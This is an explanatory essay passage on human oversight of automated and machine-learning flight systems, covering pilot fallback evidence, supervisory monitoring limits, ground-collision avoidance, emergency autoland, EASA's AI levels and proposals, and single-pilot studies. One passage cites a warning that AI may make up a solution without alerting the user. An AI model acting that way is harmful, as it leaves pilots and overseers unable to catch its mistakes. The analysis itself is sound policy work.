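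The one in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, and the true share could be much higher or lower. Some malfunctions are harmless, and an automatic system could handle others by switching to a backup. Malfunctions also tend to trigger a warning or show on an instrument, so we can't use the 20% figure to estimate how well pilots would catch a learned system smoothly approaching a taxiway instead of a runway.

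In a study for the FAA, *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) reviewed 92 publications and analysed 14 airline accidents in which the crew had prevented the worst outcome. They concluded that pilots adapt to changing conditions every day, recognise when a checklist doesn't fit the situation, and invent solutions when no procedure exists. Some of this work is easy to overlook. One pilot described listening in on the flight attendants' interphone calls and learning that a passenger was unwell, which gave the pilot early warning of a possible medical problem.

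The best-known of the 14 accidents is United Airlines flight 232. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had thought losing all three so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft crashed on landing. Of the 296 people aboard, 185 survived. Investigators later had other DC-10 pilots try to fly the same way in a simulator, and concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft safely on a runway.

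Sarter and colleagues selected these accidents because the crews did well, so the cases show what pilots can do but not how often they do it. The study also compares five accidents in which both engines failed, with very different outcomes, partly because of what the crews did. The crew of flight 232 could hardly have missed that something was wrong, whereas someone overseeing a learned system may first have to notice the problem.

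Evidence of what human pilots contribute can also be used to work toward smaller crews. The Flight Safety Foundation describes research by NASA and the FAA to measure this contribution with different crew sizes. One aim was to identify automation that could help two-pilot crews and, eventually, make smaller crews possible.

### Pritchett's objection to lone supervision

Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, agrees that pilots prevent many accidents but argues that designers waste this ability when they turn pilots into passive supervisors. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), she said that a pilot can delegate authority to an automated system and take it back, but "the human cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome".

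The system can then fly without restriction, while the pilot has to notice subtle problems and take over at once, often in a situation the pilot has rarely practised. Pritchett said people are poor at this kind of monitoring, and cited a 1951 US National Research Council report that she thinks engineers still underrate. Most autonomous systems also can't detect when they are reaching their limits and alert the supervisor, who has to wait for something to go wrong and hope to react fast enough.

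She wants systems to behave more like a good crew member. They would announce what they are doing and why, ask for help when they are near their limits, adapt to changing goals, and explain their plans in terms a busy pilot can grasp. Her example was a pilot telling a colleague, "I'm going to decrease the speed to maneuvering speed if we hit any turbulence".

A statement like this helps because the listener can check it later. Suppose the freight aircraft's system announces, ten miles out, that it will climb away if it hasn't detected the runway's white edge lights by 1,000 feet. If the aircraft passes 1,000 feet with blue lights ahead and keeps descending, the pilot has a clear reason to intervene. The selected heading on an ordinary autopilot's panel also gives the pilot something to check the aircraft's behavior against.

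A system's requests for help are harder to rely on, because a system that is wrong with high confidence won't issue one. A pilot who is used to the requests may then take their absence as a sign that all is well. Pritchett acknowledged that a system designed to work with people is harder to build than one designed to work alone. She also suggested automating routine radio calls and system checks while pilots keep more of the flying. That part of her proposal doesn't depend on the system detecting its own limits.

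### When the machine has the final say

Some aircraft already let software take control without first getting the pilot's approval. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16s simulates a recovery manoeuvre over a stored map of the terrain. If almost no room is left for the manoeuvre, the software rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving pilots, including some who had lost consciousness under high g.

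Those rescues are strong evidence that the system works in the emergencies it was built for. To judge its overall effect, we would also need to know how often it pulled up unnecessarily and how many of the rescued pilots would have recovered by themselves.

Emergency autoland lands a light aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. It starts when a passenger presses a button or the software detects that the pilot has stopped responding, and it then chooses an airport and lands the aircraft. The FAA first approved such a system, made by Garmin, in 2020. Real emergencies are rare, so it will take a long time to estimate the success rate reliably. Even ten successful landings in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.

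Software can be worth having in this role even if it is a worse pilot than a healthy human. Suppose autoland succeeds 90% of the time, a passenger alone would succeed 5% of the time, and a healthy pilot practically always succeeds. Let *q* be the share of activations in which the pilot really is incapacitated. Without autoland, the chance of a safe landing would be

0.05*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.95*q*.

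Autoland does better when this is below 0.90, which happens when *q* is above about 10.5%. It would therefore save lives on balance even if almost nine out of ten activations were false alarms. False alarms do even less harm if a healthy pilot can cancel it with one press. The main weakness is then that a confused pilot, perhaps one short of oxygen, could cancel it by mistake.

Engineers wrote explicit rules for both systems instead of training them, and each takes over only in a narrow set of circumstances. They are evidence for giving a machine authority when the human has little or no chance of acting, but not for letting a learned system overrule an alert pilot about which strip of pavement is the runway.

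### What the disagreement turns on

The unions and Pritchett seem to disagree about how good people are as a fallback, mostly because they are describing different tasks. The unions cite malfunctions and emergencies, which show that pilots are good at dealing with trouble once they know about it. Pritchett argues that pilots are bad at watching for it. Experiments on detecting rare signals support her, so a pilot is most useful as a fallback when something else raises the alarm.

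A machine's ability to raise that alarm depends on what it has to detect. Ground-collision avoidance compares the aircraft's position and motion with a map, and autoland can respond to a pilot's silence. A learned system that requests help, however, has to detect a flaw in its own decisions. The European Cockpit Association doubts that this will work, warning that AI may stop giving answers at the edge of the conditions it was designed for, or make up a solution without alerting the user. An independent check, such as the satellite-navigation one described earlier, avoids part of this difficulty.

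The remaining dispute is about who is responsible for the result. The European Cockpit Association wants humans to have both full oversight and ultimate responsibility. Holding a human responsible is fair only if they had a realistic chance to prevent the accident. The ideal overseer in the earlier worked example followed the best possible rule and still missed 56% of mistakes, so blaming that person for every miss would punish them for doing the job correctly.

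One remedy is to make more of the system's mistakes visible to the pilot, as Pritchett wants. Another is to move some of the responsibility to the manufacturer or the airline, which can test the system and decide where to use it. But if everyone shares responsibility, each party may assume that another has done the checking, whereas a pilot who is solely responsible has a strong reason to check.

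### The US pilot-in-command rule

Part 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and gives that pilot final authority over it. According to Pritchett, this applies regardless of how much automation is in use, and it also applies to remote pilots.

The freight pilot would therefore be answerable for landing on the taxiway even though the system chose it. The rule also lets the pilot disconnect the system, but it doesn't guarantee a display that shows which strip of pavement the system has picked, or the 15 seconds needed to act on it. Those depend on how manufacturers design the aircraft and what regulators require before approving it.

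### EASA's four levels

In a paper prepared for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they do without a human. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not EASA's classifications.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that sorts sensor data in the background |
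| 1 | Helps a human gather information, analyse it or decide | A camera system that points out other aircraft |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system that flies the approach while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone whose operator steps in only when alerted |

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that humans can override the AI's decisions at Level 3A but not at Level 3B.

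At Level 2, safety depends on a person noticing mistakes while the system flies. Level 3A frees the person from keeping watch, but safety then depends on the system detecting its own mistakes and alerting someone. If the system misses a mistake, nobody may find out about it.

Mitchell also said that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and expects to approve Level 3B systems in 2050. AI may develop faster than EASA expects, but if these dates hold, most civil pilots will probably first use AI as an adviser.

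### The November 2025 proposal

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes the proposal as "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI in aviation. An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft released for comment, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to respond. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* says the group that helped to draft it included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon.

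The proposed specifications aren't law yet. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules a decision on them for 2027. EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026, to connect the general specifications to existing rules for particular kinds of aviation, but the first 2026 proposal in its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, dated 28 April, was about aerodromes.

EASA told Halldale that the proposal would at first limit how safety-critical an AI system's task can be. It would also ban safety-related AI from learning in service. Developers could still retrain a system on the ground and release the new version through a controlled, documented process. This would help pilots, because a system's behaviour could change only with an announced update. The ban would apparently rule out a safety-related version of the warning system described earlier, which learned in flight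 which sensor warnings the pilot wanted.

On explainability, EASA said that operators must "understand the system's limitations" and be able to intervene safely when necessary. In its September paper, it added that the amount of explanation should suit the situation. This allows the short, checkable statements that seem to work best in a cockpit.

Override, training and handover come under what the September paper calls "a clear and workable human role". EASA lists training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery as parts of that role, and recovery is the closest of these to a handover. The paper sets no minimum time for taking control, but it warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that regulators ask developers whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

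That question could be hard to answer if regulators insist on evidence. If a developer says that the pilot will watch each approach and disconnect the system when it picks the wrong runway, a regulator could ask how many planted mistakes pilots caught in a simulator, how high the aircraft was when they acted, and how many good approaches they broke off. Showing that the system has a disconnect button would not be enough.

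### The 2026 draft on reinforcement learning and absent humans

EASA's concept papers come before its formal rules. They aren't binding, but they describe the evidence the agency is likely to want from developers. The second paper, published in 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Its worked examples include Daedalean's visual landing system and Boeing's automatic taxiing.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue, Proposed Issue 03, and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 operations in which the human is remote or absent, and reinforcement learning, the method used to train many of the AI fighter pilots.

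At Level 2, the human keeps full control and can override the AI at any moment, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the draft's opening chapters. The draft separates explanations for users, who need the right information at the right time, from technical ones for engineers and accident investigators.

For Level 3, the draft describes two kinds of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only after the system raises an alert, so they may have been doing something else when the handover begins. In delegated oversight, a separate automatic system replaces the human monitor. That system would be a kind of runtime monitor, so it too would need its own way of finding the runway.

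Under the draft, EASA could also relax the required level of engineering assurance by one step if a developer shows that an AI system makes flying safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. This favours systems like emergency autoland, where the alternative is very bad. However, the safety calculation has to include changes in how people fly. A system that prevents accidents could lose much of its benefit if pilots set out in worse weather because they rely on it.

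### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, applies to aircraft mainly through aviation rules. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the aviation rulemaking, therefore aims to address the Act's requirements for high-risk AI (Chapter III, Section 2), which include human oversight.

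The maker of a machine-learning flight system would meet these requirements through EASA's specifications and show compliance when seeking approval for the aircraft or equipment. This avoids two sets of tests for one product, but the Act's broad requirement for effective human oversight will have little practical meaning in a cockpit until EASA finishes the detailed rules.

### Flying with one pilot at the controls

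EASA has also studied whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots. The study covered conventional automation, but it matters for learned systems because a second pilot might catch their mistakes.

Aircraft manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps (extended minimum-crew operations). They argued that cockpits are already highly automated, and that new systems, procedures and training could make up for the missing pilot. A later step would be a single pilot for the whole flight. Researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre examined both ideas with surveys, interviews and two simulator experiments.

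EASA concluded in 2025 that nobody could sufficiently show that one pilot was as safe as two during cruise in current cockpits. Its main concerns were detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks, and physical needs such as going to the toilet.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) explains that a sleeping pilot is a poor emergency backup because people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 280 nautical miles in that time. Airlines already let one pilot nap in the cockpit, but European guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes and adds 20 minutes for recovery. The manufacturers' plan would leave one pilot alone for 120 to 150 minutes.

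The simulator results were mixed. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been woken. But few pilots took part in that experiment, and the woken pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again after the interruption. In another scenario, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and nobody corrected it until the second pilot returned.

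A second pilot can also notice when the other is incapacitated. In one simulation study, this took 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues concluded that cameras, heart-rate sensors and similar devices couldn't yet match a human colleague, who can notice sweating or odd control inputs and ask a question. They thought software could cross-check some predictable tasks, but not every decision.

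Rutten and colleagues concluded that flying with one pilot hasn't been shown to be equally safe, not that it is unsafe. They couldn't estimate how well some planned support systems would work because the manufacturers didn't give them details. The lack of demonstrated equal safety is a good reason not to change the rule, but it doesn't prove that the difference in safety is large.

Putting the second pilot on the ground might preserve some of the cross-checking. Sarter and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Lachter and colleagues in which two pilots handled simulated problems either side by side or in separate rooms, connected by a microphone. Performance and workload hardly differed between the two arrangements, but the pilots preferred to sit together, and when apart they were sometimes unsure who was doing what. The same confusion over authority can spoil a handover from a machine.

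### Replies from unions and industry

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association said the finding "could not be clearer", according to FLYER, and considered the idea of single-pilot airliners stalled for now. In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots called the result "not a final verdict" but a reminder that commercial convenience must not compromise safety.

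Industry has been less vocal in public. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research. Airbus, Embraer, Dassault and the airlines' association IATA had joined the study's consultation group, alongside the pilots' associations. Ferraiuolo's *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (2025) says the subject was so sensitive that EASA decided the researchers should not present the project at public events.

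Unions want to protect their members' jobs as well as passengers, and manufacturers hope to sell aircraft that need fewer pilots on long flights. But the savings may be smaller than either side supposes. Rutten and colleagues expected no clear economic benefit from the cruise arrangement unless regulators also let pilots work longer hours.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. EASA calls the possible next step a "Smart Cockpit", which would reduce workload and monitor the pilot's alertness. It first wants proof that this technology helps on normal two-pilot flights.

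This order protects passengers while the evidence accumulates, but the second pilot will catch some of the new system's mistakes, so a good record with two pilots won't show how one would manage alone. To find out, airlines would have to record each time the second pilot caught something that both the system and the first pilot had missed. Pilots may not report every case, because many would take only a few words to correct.
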